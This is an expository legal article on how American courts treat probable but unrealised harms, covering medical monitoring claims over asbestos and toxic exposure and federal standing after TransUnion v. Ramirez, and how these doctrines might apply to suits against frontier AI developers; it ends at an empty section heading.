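# Legal doctrines for harms that are probable but have not yet occurred, and whether they reach frontier AI developers

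## What a court needs before it will act on a risk

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue those who have wronged them, usually for money. In most tort cases the harm has already happened by the time anyone sues, as when a car hits a pedestrian or a drug damages a liver. In a smaller group of cases, the plaintiff (the person who sues) is unhurt, or not yet visibly hurt, and wants the court to act because the defendant has made some future harm more likely. Workers who breathed asbestos and consumers with false entries in their credit files have brought such claims for risk alone. Since 2025 people have also asked courts to restrain frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American courts have rejected many suits over future harm and let some proceed, and the outcome usually depends on a few basic rules.

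### Negligence and the injury requirement

The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. To win, a plaintiff must prove all four of its elements. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) gives the usual list: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care and breached it by careless conduct, the plaintiff suffered harm, and the carelessness caused the harm.

A negligence suit brought before the harm occurs lacks a present injury, meaning bodily, property or financial harm that the plaintiff has already suffered. Duty is seldom the obstacle where physical harm is at stake, since everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, and breach need not be an obstacle either. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Oregon dismissed the claim of a smoker who alleged that years of cigarettes had raised her risk of lung cancer, because a threat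 of future physical harm is not enough for a negligence claim. Adar and Perry also cite a federal appeals court's remark that speeding is wrongful but is not a tort if the driver injures nobody. The French and German civil codes also require harm for fault-based liability.

In *Caronia v Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2013), Judge Pigott, writing for New York's highest court, gave three purposes for the injury requirement: it defines who has a claim, gives the judge or jury something to find, and keeps unfounded claims out of court. Once a plaintiff has proved some injury, even one too slight to notice at the time, New York courts may award damages for the later losses she can reasonably expect, including losses that have not occurred by the time of trial. A person who has no injury recovers nothing, even if her risk of future loss is large.

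Adar and Perry think the harm requirement is incoherent. Duty and breach both concern conduct, and the conduct is complete once the defendant exposes someone to an unreasonable risk. Whether harm follows is partly luck. They would drop the requirement and let the endangered person sue at once, for a court order or for damages scaled to the risk. They acknowledge that this would be a sharp break with existing law. Courts that wanted to help such plaintiffs have instead taken one of two approaches. Some have found that the risk already caused a different harm, such as fear or the cost of medical tests. Others have treated the risk itself, or the loss of a chance to avoid it, as a harm.

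Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took all due care, as with storing explosives in a populated area, but the plaintiff must still prove harm. Nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their land (private nuisance) or with a right the public shares, such as health or safety (public nuisance). Judges will sometimes stop a nuisance before it starts.

### Damages and injunctions, federal and state courts

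Damages are money that makes up for a loss, so a court needs a loss to measure before it can award them. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Because it can prevent a loss, it better suits a plaintiff who fears future harm. But on Adar and Perry's reading of current doctrine, a worker whose employer is negligently exposing him to asbestos cannot use negligence law even to stop the exposure, since without harm there is no negligence for a court to remedy. Someone who wants an order before any injury therefore has good reason to rely on nuisance or on a statute.

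The choice of court matters too. The United States has fifty state court systems and a federal one, and tort law is mostly state law, which judges develop case by case and which varies from state to state. Federal courts also hear many state-law claims, and when a state's law is unsettled they can refer the question to that state's highest court. In *Caronia*, longtime smokers sued in federal court for a programme of lung scans, and the federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed such a claim, and it answered no.

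Article III of the Constitution also limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring standing, the plaintiff's entitlement to bring the case. To have standing, the plaintiff must show an injury in fact that is traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a favourable ruling would probably redress (Bradley and Young, 2024, *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*). An injury in fact must be concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. Article III does not bind state courts, which apply their own rules about who may sue.

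Standing is separate from the merits, which concern whether the plaintiff's claim is sound. A judge decides standing at the outset, while the merits may go to a jury. The probability of a future harm can matter at both stages, and again at the end, when a judge decides whether the danger is great enough to justify an order. A plaintiff who passes one stage may still fail the next. The remedy sought also matters. Bradley and Young report the Supreme Court's position that a risk of future injury can support a federal suit for an injunction, but cannot by itself support a suit that seeks only damages.

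### More likely than not

Civil courts decide disputed facts by the preponderance standard, which treats a fact as proved if it is more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that this is the default in American civil cases. Courts depart from it when a statute or the Constitution requires stronger proof, and in rare cases of government coercion, such as taking away a person's citizenship. In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (2023), the English judge Lord Leggatt explained that wrongly denying a claimant money she is owed is no worse than wrongly making a defendant pay, so the law divides the risk of error evenly between them.

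Suppose a plaintiff has lost $1 million and the only open question is whether the defendant caused the loss. She receives the full $1 million if the evidence puts the probability at 51%, but nothing if it puts it at 49%. Lord Hoffmann described proof as a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1" in the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008).

Some real cases fall close to the one-half threshold for proving causation. When a defendant raises a risk from a background level *b* to *r*, and the harm then occurs, the probability that the defendant's conduct caused it is roughly (*r* − *b*) / *r*, which exceeds one half only if the defendant more than doubled the risk. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) gives examples on both sides of that threshold. In *McBride v. United States*, a 1972 malpractice case, negligent treatment raised the patient's risk from 15% to between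 30% and 35%. The formula gives 50% to 57%, and the plaintiff won full damages. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle*, a 1986 case about an intrauterine device, the risk of pelvic inflammatory disease rose from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. The formula gives 23% to 47%, and the plaintiff, who had fallen ill, won nothing. Pressman would compensate both plaintiffs for part of their loss.

The all-or-nothing rule applies to questions about what happened in the past or what caused it, but courts treat the future differently. Leggatt's example is divorce, where judges reduce a financial award by the estimated chance that the recipient will remarry, without any scientific basis for the number. So judges can put a price on a 10% chance when they have to. A healthy plaintiff with a 10% chance of cancer loses more because the law requires an injury than because the chance is hard to calculate.

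Statistics can also fail to persuade even when they show a probability high enough to meet the standard of proof. Leggatt asked his audience to consider a case in which a blue bus runs someone down, and the only evidence that the bus was the defendant's is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. About a third of those who answered thought that this did not prove the case. A plaintiff who relies on risk alone often has little evidence besides such statistics.

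### Three uncertainties

Bradley and Young criticize judges and scholars for seeking one theory of "probabilistic" injury when the cases raise different problems. It helps to separate three questions.

It may be uncertain whether the harm will happen at all. The smokers in *Caronia* knew what they had inhaled and who had made it, but no one knew whether they would ever develop lung cancer.

In some cases, the harm has already happened and the dispute is over whether the defendant caused it. In *Marder*, the uncertainty was about the origin of a known illness. Such a plaintiff has a present injury, and her difficulty is meeting the preponderance standard, which requires her to show that the defendant more likely than not caused it.

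A court may refuse to hear a case when harm to someone is almost certain but the victim is unknown. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged federal rules that exempted small timber sales from public notice and appeal. The groups had hundreds of thousands of members who used forests across the country, and Justice Breyer argued in dissent that some of them were virtually certain to be affected. The majority refused to let the case proceed without a particular member facing a particular sale. Bradley and Young defend the result because the figures showed that someone would be affected, but not who, where, when or how, and judges decide better with a concrete case in front of them. Lower courts have differed. In 2008 a federal appeals court let a civil rights organisation challenge a Florida voter registration law after estimating that the law covered about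 200 of its members and would wrongly reject 2% of minority applicants. On those figures, the chance that at least one member would be rejected was 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

Evidence that helps answer one of these questions may not help answer the others. For example, a study can prove that a chemical causes cancer without showing that a given worker will get it. Even a forecast that thousands will fall ill does not show whether the plaintiff will be one of them.

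### Reasons to wait and reasons to act early

The U.S. Supreme Court made the fullest judicial case for waiting until harm appears in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). A railway pipefitter without symptoms sued over his exposure to asbestos, and his employer won even though it admitted negligence. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, doubted that judges and juries could separate serious claims from trivial ones when contact with carcinogens is so common. He cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos alone through their work. He feared that tens of millions of possible plaintiffs would lead to "unlimited and unpredictable liability".

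He also worried that paying people who may never fall ill would leave companies with less money for those who do. Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years of check-ups, or $34,200 in total, while a group of asbestos manufacturers had been settling with people who were actually injured for about $12,500 on average. Pigott repeated this concern in *Caronia* and added that courts lack the expertise to run a medical programme, so the legislature should decide whether to create one.

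These arguments rest on consequences that the judges who made them did not claim to have measured. The U.S. Supreme Court said it had not tried to balance the competing considerations, and it accepted that early tests can reduce later illness and that making a negligently exposed worker pay for them is in some way unfair. The arguments also apply mainly to damages. An order to stop an activity does not use up money that sick people need, though it may halt an activity that would never have hurt anyone.

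Some harms, however, are beyond repair by the time they become visible. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting from Pigott's opinion, pointed out that lung cancer usually shows symptoms only after it has spread, when survival rates are in single digits, while a scan can find it early enough for treatment to work. Requiring these smokers to wait for an injury therefore delayed any remedy until it was of little use. Adar and Perry add that if the aim is to prevent unreasonable risks, it is roundabout to let some people come to harm and then make the defendant pay them in the hope of deterring other companies.

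Deterrence of that kind also requires a defendant who can pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) observes that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against the part of a disaster that exceeds its resources. A firm worth $10 billion would lose the same $10 billion whether it caused $10 billion of harm or $1 trillion.

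Courts' usual reasons for waiting until harm occurs assume a later trial, at which a sick plaintiff can prove her illness and a company can pay for it. Ordinary tort law already covers much of what might go wrong with frontier AI. If a developer carelessly lets a model release a computer worm that damages millions of machines, the owners can sue, and van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that they would win. But some of the people now asking courts to step in, including the plaintiffs who sued five companies in California in November 2026, fear much larger harms. After the worst of these, there would be no one left to compensate, no solvent defendant to collect from, and probably no court. If a catastrophe would reach everyone, a court has little reason to doubt that the plaintiff would be among the victims, but it must still decide whether the catastrophe will happen at all. That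 is harder to judge than in the asbestos cases, where doctors could count earlier deaths.

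## Workers exposed to asbestos: medical monitoring before any illness

A healthy worker who has breathed asbestos usually cannot prove that he will ever fall ill, but he may be able to prove that he needs regular tests. In a medical monitoring claim, the plaintiff asks the defendant to cover the cost of tests for a disease he may develop because of the defendant's conduct, and he claims that cost, rather than the disease, as his loss.

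No American court accepted such a claim until the 1980s, according to *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2024), a critical article by two lawyers at a firm that defends companies. The earliest decision it cites is *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984), in which a federal appeals court defended the idea with a hypothetical traffic accident. A motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks down a man, who lands on his head. Doctors recommend tests, which find nothing wrong. The judges thought it plain that the motorcyclist should pay for the tests, even though they found no injury. Courts have disagreed ever since about whether people who have inhaled or drunk a dangerous substance should also have their tests paid for.

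### Buckley and the snowmen of Grand Central

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley was a railway pipefitter who worked in the steam tunnels of Grand Central Terminal. For three years from 1985, he spent about an hour a workday removing insulation that contained asbestos. He had no protective gear at first, and he and the other pipefitters came out so white with dust that they became known as "the snowmen of Grand Central". In 1987 he attended a class on asbestos and began to fear cancer. One of his experts estimated that the exposure had added 1% to 5% to his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos-related disease, and the other estimated 1% to 3%, both after allowing for his years of smoking. Regular check-ups since 1989 had found no disease.

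Buckley sued under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which makes railways liable for an "injury" that their negligence causes to a worker. He sought damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of future medical check-ups. His was the test case for as many as 140 other workers who had complained of the same exposure. Federal courts interpret "injury" in light of state tort law, so the Supreme Court surveyed state decisions, and state judges have relied on its reasoning ever since.

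The claim for fear failed. Courts compensate negligently caused distress only in certain categories of case, including those where the plaintiff suffered a "physical impact" or was in immediate danger of one. Buckley argued that the dust was an impact. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, limited the category to contacts that cause or threaten immediate injury, such as a train collision. He also doubted that a jury could tell whether someone's distress at a rise in the risk of death from, say, 23% to 28% was genuine and reasonable. Buckley's behaviour illustrated the difficulty, because he had kept smoking and had stayed in insulation work when he could have transferred. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, thought the dust was an impact but agreed that the claim should fail, because Buckley had offered no objective evidence of severe distress.

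Workers who already have an asbestos disease have stronger claims. In *Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers* (2003), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a railway worker with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, could recover for his fear of later developing cancer. Kinnaird, who had been on the railway's legal team, explains in *Fear-of-Cancer Claims After Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers* (2003) that the majority distinguished *Buckley* as a case about exposure alone. After the two decisions, a worker with asbestosis can recover for fear of cancer, but a colleague without symptoms cannot, even if both face the same risk.

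The majority was more tentative about the check-ups. Courts normally award tort damages as a single lump sum and ignore any insurance the plaintiff has. Breyer found that the state courts which allowed monitoring without an injury had not endorsed it on those terms. Several had suggested or required a court-supervised fund instead. Besides the fear of mass claims, he gave practical reasons for their caution. A plaintiff should recover only for tests that the exposure made necessary, and those can be hard to identify. Buckley's expert conceded that the American Cancer Society recommended regular colon screening anyway, and would not rule out that a smoker like Buckley would benefit from chest X-rays even if he had never touched asbestos. Safety regulations already required many employers to monitor exposed workers, so some plaintiffs would collect money for tests they could get free. The Court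 rejected only an unqualified right to a lump sum and left open whether railway workers could recover under a "more finely tailored" rule.

Ginsburg would have allowed the claim. She thought Buckley had already suffered an injury, because the railway's negligence had left him with a medical bill that other people do not face. She wrote that doctors often disagree about which tests are best, but that juries in tort cases decide harder questions. She thought the fear of tens of millions of claims was overblown, because few people could prove that an employer had negligently exposed them to a known hazard and so substantially raised their risk of a grave disease. She added that an employer could avoid liability by providing the tests itself, since the worker would then have no cost to recover. Breyer answered that this might not work, because the ordinary rule ignores payment from other sources.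 Ginsburg's sharpest complaint was that the majority had discussed the form of payment without deciding whether Buckley was entitled to anything. She read the decision as allowing him to return to the lower court and ask for the money in some other form.

Neither opinion compared the cost of the tests with the number of deaths they might prevent, but the figures allow a rough estimate. If 140 workers had Buckley's exposure and his annual bill of $950, testing them for 36 years would cost about $4.8 million. The experts' widest range, 1% to 5%, implies between one and seven extra deaths in that group. Even if the tests prevented all seven, which no screening programme would achieve, the cost would be over $680,000 per death prevented. Whether the money is well spent depends heavily on how much early detection helps, which courts that allow these claims require the plaintiff to prove.

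### What a plaintiff has to prove

Ginsburg took her list of four requirements from *In re Paoli Railroad Yard PCB Litigation*, a 1990 federal appeals court decision applying Pennsylvania law. Under *Paoli*, the plaintiff needs expert testimony for each requirement. Other courts' lists differ in detail, but most have something like these four elements.

1. The defendant's negligence exposed the plaintiff, to a significant degree, to a substance proven to be hazardous. This element excludes trivial contact with common carcinogens and makes sure that the person who pays was at fault.

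2. The exposure significantly increased the plaintiff's risk of a serious disease that takes time to appear. Without this element, people could claim for remote risks or minor conditions.

3. Because of the exposure, a reasonable doctor would prescribe different tests from those the plaintiff would need anyway. The defendant then pays for the extra tests and not for the plaintiff's ordinary health care.

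4. Tests exist that make it possible to detect the disease early, and early treatment helps. If nothing can be done for the patient, a test only brings the bad news forward, and the main reason for paying before anyone is ill disappears.

It remains unclear how large an increase in risk must be to count as "significant." Schwartz and Appel report some examples from a draft rule that the American Law Institute debated in 2023. A doubling or tripling of risk may be insignificant if the disease remains extremely unlikely, while a rise from 0.8% to 2% is well above the threshold. In a group of 1,000 people, a rise from 0.8% to 2% means 12 additional cases of cancer, and 980 people who never get the disease. An increased risk of male pattern baldness would not qualify, however large the increase, because the condition is not serious enough.

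None of the 1,000 could prove that cancer was more likely than not, but they do not have to. Under the preponderance standard, they must prove that they need the tests, and a doctor can reasonably order a scan for someone with a 2% risk. The *Paoli* judges therefore said that the claim does not require courts "to speculate about the probability of future injury". That is only partly right, because a court needs some estimate of the risk to decide whether the tests are worth having, although a rough estimate may be enough.

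### Paying for tests but not for risk or fear

In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), ten years before *Buckley*, New Jersey's highest court separated the cost of medical tests from the risk that makes them necessary. A landfill run by Jackson Township had leaked toxic pollutants into the groundwater and contaminated the wells of 339 residents. According to a later New Jersey opinion published by Justia, some had drunk the water for up to six years before they found out, and the residents then went 20 months without running water. Justice Stein's opinion dealt with each loss separately. The residents kept their compensation for the months without running water but lost their award for emotional distress, because a New Jersey statute shields public bodies from most such claims. The court also upheld about $8 million for annual medical check-ups.

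The residents had also asked for money for the increased risk of disease itself. Their experts agreed that the risk had risen but could not say by how much, and the court refused to compensate a risk that no one could quantify. It thought such claims too speculative, and noted that residents who later fell ill could sue then, because neither the time limit nor the earlier lawsuit would bar them. Justice Handler, dissenting on this point, would have compensated the risk. The court did not decide whether it would compensate a risk that an expert could quantify.

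The New Jersey court returned to the problem two years later in a suit against private companies, *Mauro v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (Stein, 1989). The plaintiff was a repairman whose lungs already showed changes from asbestos but who did not have cancer. The court held that he could recover for a future cancer only if he would probably develop it, and his expert could not say that he would. He could still claim for medical surveillance and for the distress that his present condition caused. In New Jersey, then, a plaintiff with a 20% risk of cancer cannot recover for the risk itself, even if he already has a physical injury, but he may be entitled to medical tests because of it.

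The California Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993). Firestone had dumped toxic waste at a landfill that did not permit it, and in 1984 people living nearby discovered the chemicals in their wells. The court addressed both their fear of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring.

For monitoring, the court listed factors to weigh rather than conditions that a plaintiff must meet one by one: the extent of the exposure, the toxicity of the chemicals, the seriousness of the disease, the value of detecting it early, and the increase in the plaintiff's risk compared with both her own risk without the exposure and the risk to the public at large. She need not show that she will probably become ill. Monitoring costs are recoverable as damages in an ordinary negligence suit, not through a separate tort, as the California Supreme Court noted when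 it returned to the subject in 2003.

The rule for fear of cancer is much stricter than the rule for monitoring. A plaintiff without a physical injury can recover only if reliable medical or scientific opinion supports her belief that she will more likely than not develop cancer because of the exposure. Buckley's added risk of at most 5% might have let him recover the cost of medical tests in California, but it was far below this threshold. The court made an exception where the defendant acted with "oppression, fraud or malice", and there a plaintiff needs only a serious fear based on a significant risk.

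The exception mattered in *Potter* itself. *The Potter Standard* (Newell 1996) describes how the plant engineer wrote to the heads of the plant, after the factory went back to dumping its waste at the landfill, that this broke California law. The more-likely-than-not rule does protect a merely careless polluter against almost every claim for fear. Still, a court has some reason to treat claims for fear differently from claims for the cost of medical tests. Doctors can say whether a scan is medically justified and what it costs, while a jury assessing fear has little except the plaintiff's own account.

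### Funds and lump sums

The New Jersey court let the *Ayers* residents keep their lump sum, but it recommended a court-supervised fund for future cases. Such a fund pays for tests as people have them. The court can adjust it if medical advice changes and can return any remaining money to the defendant. Courts in Arizona and Utah took the same approach, as did the California court in a footnote to *Potter*.

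The main argument for a fund is that people may not spend a lump sum on tests. Schwartz and Appel quote a commentary suggesting that a healthy plaintiff would rather spend the money on "a new home, car or vacation", and cite cases in which claimants used their awards for things other than tests. A fund meets that objection and several of Breyer's, because it pays only for tests that claimants undergo, and a court can limit it to costs their insurance does not cover.

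Opponents also object that courts are poorly equipped to run the fund. In *Henry v. Dow Chemical Co.* (2005), in which residents sought screening after exposure to dioxin, Michigan's highest court said that courts lacked both the technical expertise and the staff. Schwartz and Appel list the decisions involved, including who qualifies, how often to test them, how long the programme should last, and whether the benefits of screening outweigh the harm from false alarms. These are real burdens. Courts do supervise large settlement funds, but usually after the parties have agreed on most of those details.

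### The Massachusetts smokers

The plaintiffs in *Donovan v. Philip Morris* tried to satisfy the injury requirement instead of asking the court to abandon it. They were Massachusetts residents aged 50 or over who had smoked the equivalent of a pack of Marlboros a day for 20 years, and none had been diagnosed with lung cancer. They wanted the company to pay for low-dose chest CT scans, which can find small tumours. Philip Morris replied that state law required a present physical injury with objective symptoms.

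In *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled against the company. The court reasoned that the injury rule had developed for accidents, which cause immediate, visible damage, and was poorly suited to toxic exposure. To recover, a plaintiff had to show that the exposure had produced at least "subcellular changes" that substantially raised her risk of serious disease. She also had to show that an effective test existed, and that early detection followed by prompt treatment would significantly reduce the danger of death or the severity of the illness. The court left open whether a plaintiff could recover if her exposure called for tests but had not yet changed her body.

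*Donovan* can be read as modestly extending the old rule or as ending it. A change in the cells gives a court something physical to find, which was one of Judge Pigott's reasons for requiring an injury when New York refused a similar claim in *Caronia*. Requiring such a change may not exclude many people, though, since 20 years of smoking will alter almost anyone's lungs. *Tort Law — Proof of Harm in Tobacco Cases* (2010), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, observes that advances in medicine have blurred the line between being ill and being at risk of illness. As tests improve, doctors will find more such changes in people who feel well.

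Medical progress also affected the deadline for suing. Philip Morris argued that the smokers had waited too long. The court held that the clock would not start until both the plaintiff's body had changed enough to call for testing and doctors had accepted a screening test as effective. A person exposed decades ago may therefore gain a claim when doctors accept a better scan.

The smokers still had to prove wrongdoing, and they argued that Philip Morris had sold Marlboros with more carcinogens than necessary. In December 2014, the federal judge denied part of their request for judgment without a trial because they could not prove that the company could feasibly have marketed a safer cigarette, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA* (2014). The case went to a jury, which found for Philip Morris in February 2016. More than nine years after suing, the smokers had established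 an important legal rule but had not won the scans they sought. Buckley's employer, by contrast, had admitted its negligence and disputed only whether he had an injury, and he lost on that point.

### Refusals in New Hampshire and Colorado

Most state high courts that have considered the question since *Buckley* have refused these claims, including all three that Schwartz and Appel count between 2020 and early 2024. The Illinois court rejected a claim by Chicago residents who feared lead from the city's water lines. The Delaware court rejected one over ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, from a chemical plant.

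The third was New Hampshire. In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain Performance Plastics* (2023), people who lived near a factory had been exposed to PFOA, a long-lasting industrial chemical. The court held that an increased risk of disease is not a legal injury for someone with no present physical injury, whether she seeks monitoring as a separate claim or as a remedy within a negligence suit. The holding therefore also rules out awarding monitoring to such plaintiffs as an item of damages, which some courts reluctant to create new torts have done.

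Residents of neighbouring Vermont who sued the same company over the same chemical did better. In 2019, a federal judge there refused to apply the physical-injury rule without first asking what purpose it served. Geistfeld (2024) quotes this part of the ruling with approval in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*. Vermont's legislature has since created a statutory right to medical monitoring.

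In October 2025, Colorado's appeals court held in *Smith v. Terumo BCT* that a plaintiff cannot establish standing "based solely on an allegation" that the defendant raised his risk of future illness. Edward Smith Jr. had sued two companies that sterilised medical equipment with ethylene oxide, seeking "the cost of a program of diagnostic testing" for a proposed class of people exposed to the gas (Lowenstein Sandler, *Chemical Exposure Alone Is Insufficient for Toxic Tort Standing in Colorado*). According to McGuireWoods (2025), the court found that he lacked standing even if his body had absorbed the gas and broken it down, as he alleged, and that the cost of the tests could not substitute for an injury. Dechert (2025) describes the ruling as the state's first appellate decision on monitoring without physical injury. All three summaries come from commercial law firms, but they agree on the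 holding.

The Colorado court went further than New Hampshire's, which rejected the claim on the merits. Colorado's judges held that Smith lacked standing under the state's own rule, which, like the federal one, requires an injury in fact. The result is strange because Smith says he must pay for tests, and an expense is about as concrete as losses get. The court reasoned that a plaintiff cannot turn a feared harm into a present one by spending money to guard against it.

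On 31 August, the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) declined Smith's request to review the decision. Justice Hood would have heard the case to decide whether a greater risk of serious disease, together with the present cost of medically necessary tests, amounts to an injury. The appeals court's decision stands for now, but the justices can still take up that question later because declining review did not decide it.

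### The American Law Institute's rule

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Its Restatements set out judge-made law as rules, which courts often follow but need not. In 2020 its drafters proposed, for the first time in a Restatement, that people without a present injury should be able to recover the cost of medical monitoring.

The version that members of the American Law Institute debated in 2023 contained the usual elements and expressly stated that the plaintiff needs no "manifestation of present bodily harm". Four attempts to change it failed that year, according to the Institute's instructions for the next meeting. One would have required present physical injury. Another would have barred monitoring awards that put compensation for people already injured at significant risk. Members ran out of time before voting on the section as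 a whole.

Members of the American Law Institute defeated a motion to replace the text and approved the draft in May 2024, according to the Institute's *Actions Taken at the Annual Meeting* (2024). They approved the complete volume on 19 May 2025. The Institute's announcement, *Torts* (2025), says the approved drafts represent the Institute's official position until it publishes the final text. The rule does not bind courts, and Colorado's appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *Smith* five months after the 2025 approval.

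Members also argued about whether the rule restates existing law. The drafters first said that a slim majority of courts supported it, but by 2023 they said that the jurisdictions that had squarely considered the question were about equally divided. An appendix to their 2024 draft lists 16 states and the District of Columbia as allowing or appearing to allow monitoring without a present injury, and 19 states as rejecting or appearing to reject it. Two members who opposed the rule, John Beisner and James Beck, counted 14 jurisdictions in favour and 28 against. The counts differ partly because the drafters list Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York as allowing such claims if the plaintiff proves a cellular change or something similar, while the opponents list them as rejecting claims without injury.

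The drafters' strongest arguments are that early tests can save lives and money, and that making the wrongdoer pay for them compensates the victim and deters carelessness. They also appeal to an old rule of damages, under which an injured person must take reasonable steps to limit her losses and can charge the wrongdoer for the cost. Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who favours recovery, builds on that rule. A reasonable test costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent, so in his view it reduces the total a negligent defendant would otherwise pay.

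That last step assumes that the people who fall ill would sue and win. Many would not, because it is hard to prove years later which exposure caused a cancer. Paying for tests is therefore an extra cost for a defendant who expects to escape most of those suits. This may be as much an argument for monitoring as against it, since such a defendant otherwise has too little reason to be careful.

Both sides rely on the experience of states that have allowed these claims. Geistfeld says that the feared surge in lawsuits has not happened. Schwartz and Appel point to West Virginia, whose highest court recognised the claim in 1999. One class of about 8,500 people won $130 million there, or roughly $15,000 each, and another case made blood tests available to around 50,000. Interest in such suits fell after the court ruled in 2010 that plaintiffs in them could not collect punitive damages (sums added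 to punish the defendant). Louisiana's highest court dropped the injury requirement in 1998, but the legislature soon restored it. These examples show that monitoring can attract very large claims and that a court can discourage them by limiting what plaintiffs and their lawyers stand to gain, but they do not show that sick people went unpaid.

That fear of leaving the sick with less is the most serious objection, and the history of asbestos claims gives it some support. Schwartz and Appel report that asbestos liabilities have bankrupted more than 140 companies. According to Geistfeld, the trusts that took over the debts have paid between 1.1% and just under 60% of each claim's value, and many have no money left. He accepts that the worst injuries should usually be paid for first, but he denies that people with cancer today deserve priority over those who will have it later, when a test might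 spare the second group an injury that money cannot repair. He would deduct whatever the plaintiff's insurance covers and cap the award at the amount an injured person could recover from a bankrupt defendant. A cap at the $12,500 average settlement in *Buckley* would have cut Buckley's $34,200 by almost two-thirds. Geistfeld's proposal answers much of Breyer's worry about money, but it would leave some plaintiffs unable to pay for all their tests.

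The Institute's draft left similar limits to the judge. Its commentary calls for a court-supervised fund in all but exceptional cases, and suggests that courts might deduct insurance or excuse a defendant whose liability would be practically unlimited. Unlike most of the decisions behind it, however, the draft did not require the plaintiff to have been exposed to a toxic substance. Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Florida all require exposure to a proven hazardous substance, and Beck found only Nevada willing to go beyond toxic exposure. A plaintiff seeking monitoring because of another kind of product, such as an AI system, could cite the Institute's commentary but very few cases.

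## People wrongly flagged in credit files: federal standing for those at risk

Medical monitoring claims depend mainly on state tort law, but anyone who sues over a risk in federal court must also have standing. The leading decision on standing and risk is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The dispute began in February 2011, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told him that Nissan would not sell to him because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead.

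TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sold businesses an extra service that checked customers' names against the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to use reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. For a wilful violation, the Act lets a consumer collect $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. A jury awarded each member of the class about $7,300. An appeals court then cut the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million.

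Before trial, the two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports on 1,853 of these people during seven months of 2011, and none on the other 6,332. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had standing to sue over TransUnion's careless procedures. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, looked for a traditional harm that resembled theirs and found it in defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim receive the falsehood. He compared an alert that stays in a company's database to an insulting letter left in its author's desk drawer. The 6,332 lost their share of the award, about $31 million at the reduced rate.

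Congress had given the whole class a right to sue, but Kavanaugh wrote that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". Otherwise, he argued, Congress could let virtually anyone sue any company over any violation of federal law, even though general law enforcement is the executive's job. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought this rule was new and wrong. He wrote that for centuries courts had required proof of damage from people suing over a duty owed to the whole community, but only proof of a violation from people suing over their own private rights. The first Congress had let copyright holders collect fixed sums by proving only a violation.

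### Why risk can support an injunction but not damages

The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their alerts at any moment. Kavanaugh accepted that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can ask for an injunction to prevent the harm. He reasoned that damages are different because time will show whether the harm occurs. If it does, the victim can sue for it then, and if it does not, she has lost nothing. He gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and has no reason to sue if she arrives safely.

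Kavanaugh's opinion for the Supreme Court left open whether people could still get damages if knowing about a risk caused them a separate harm, such as distress. The 6,332 could not use this argument because they had no evidence that they knew about the alerts.

The class members who could not show that their reports had been sent out had a good statistical argument. The Act let them claim for a 46-month period, but the agreed figures covered only seven months. In those seven months, TransUnion sent out alerts on about 23% of the class. If the rest ran the same risk in every other seven-month stretch, TransUnion would have sent out alerts on about 76% of them during the remaining 39 months, since 1 − 0.774^(39/7) ≈ 0.76. Each would then more likely than not have suffered the same harm as Ramirez. The true figure may be lower, because people who did not apply for credit in one period may be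 less likely to apply in another. The plaintiffs made a similar point without the calculation: they had all requested copies of their files, which people usually do when they are about to seek credit. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but thought it too weak to prove that TransUnion had sent out any particular number of their reports. He noted that their lawyers could have contacted them and asked. Thomas asked what percentage would be enough if 25% was not.

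### "Certainly impending" and "substantial risk"

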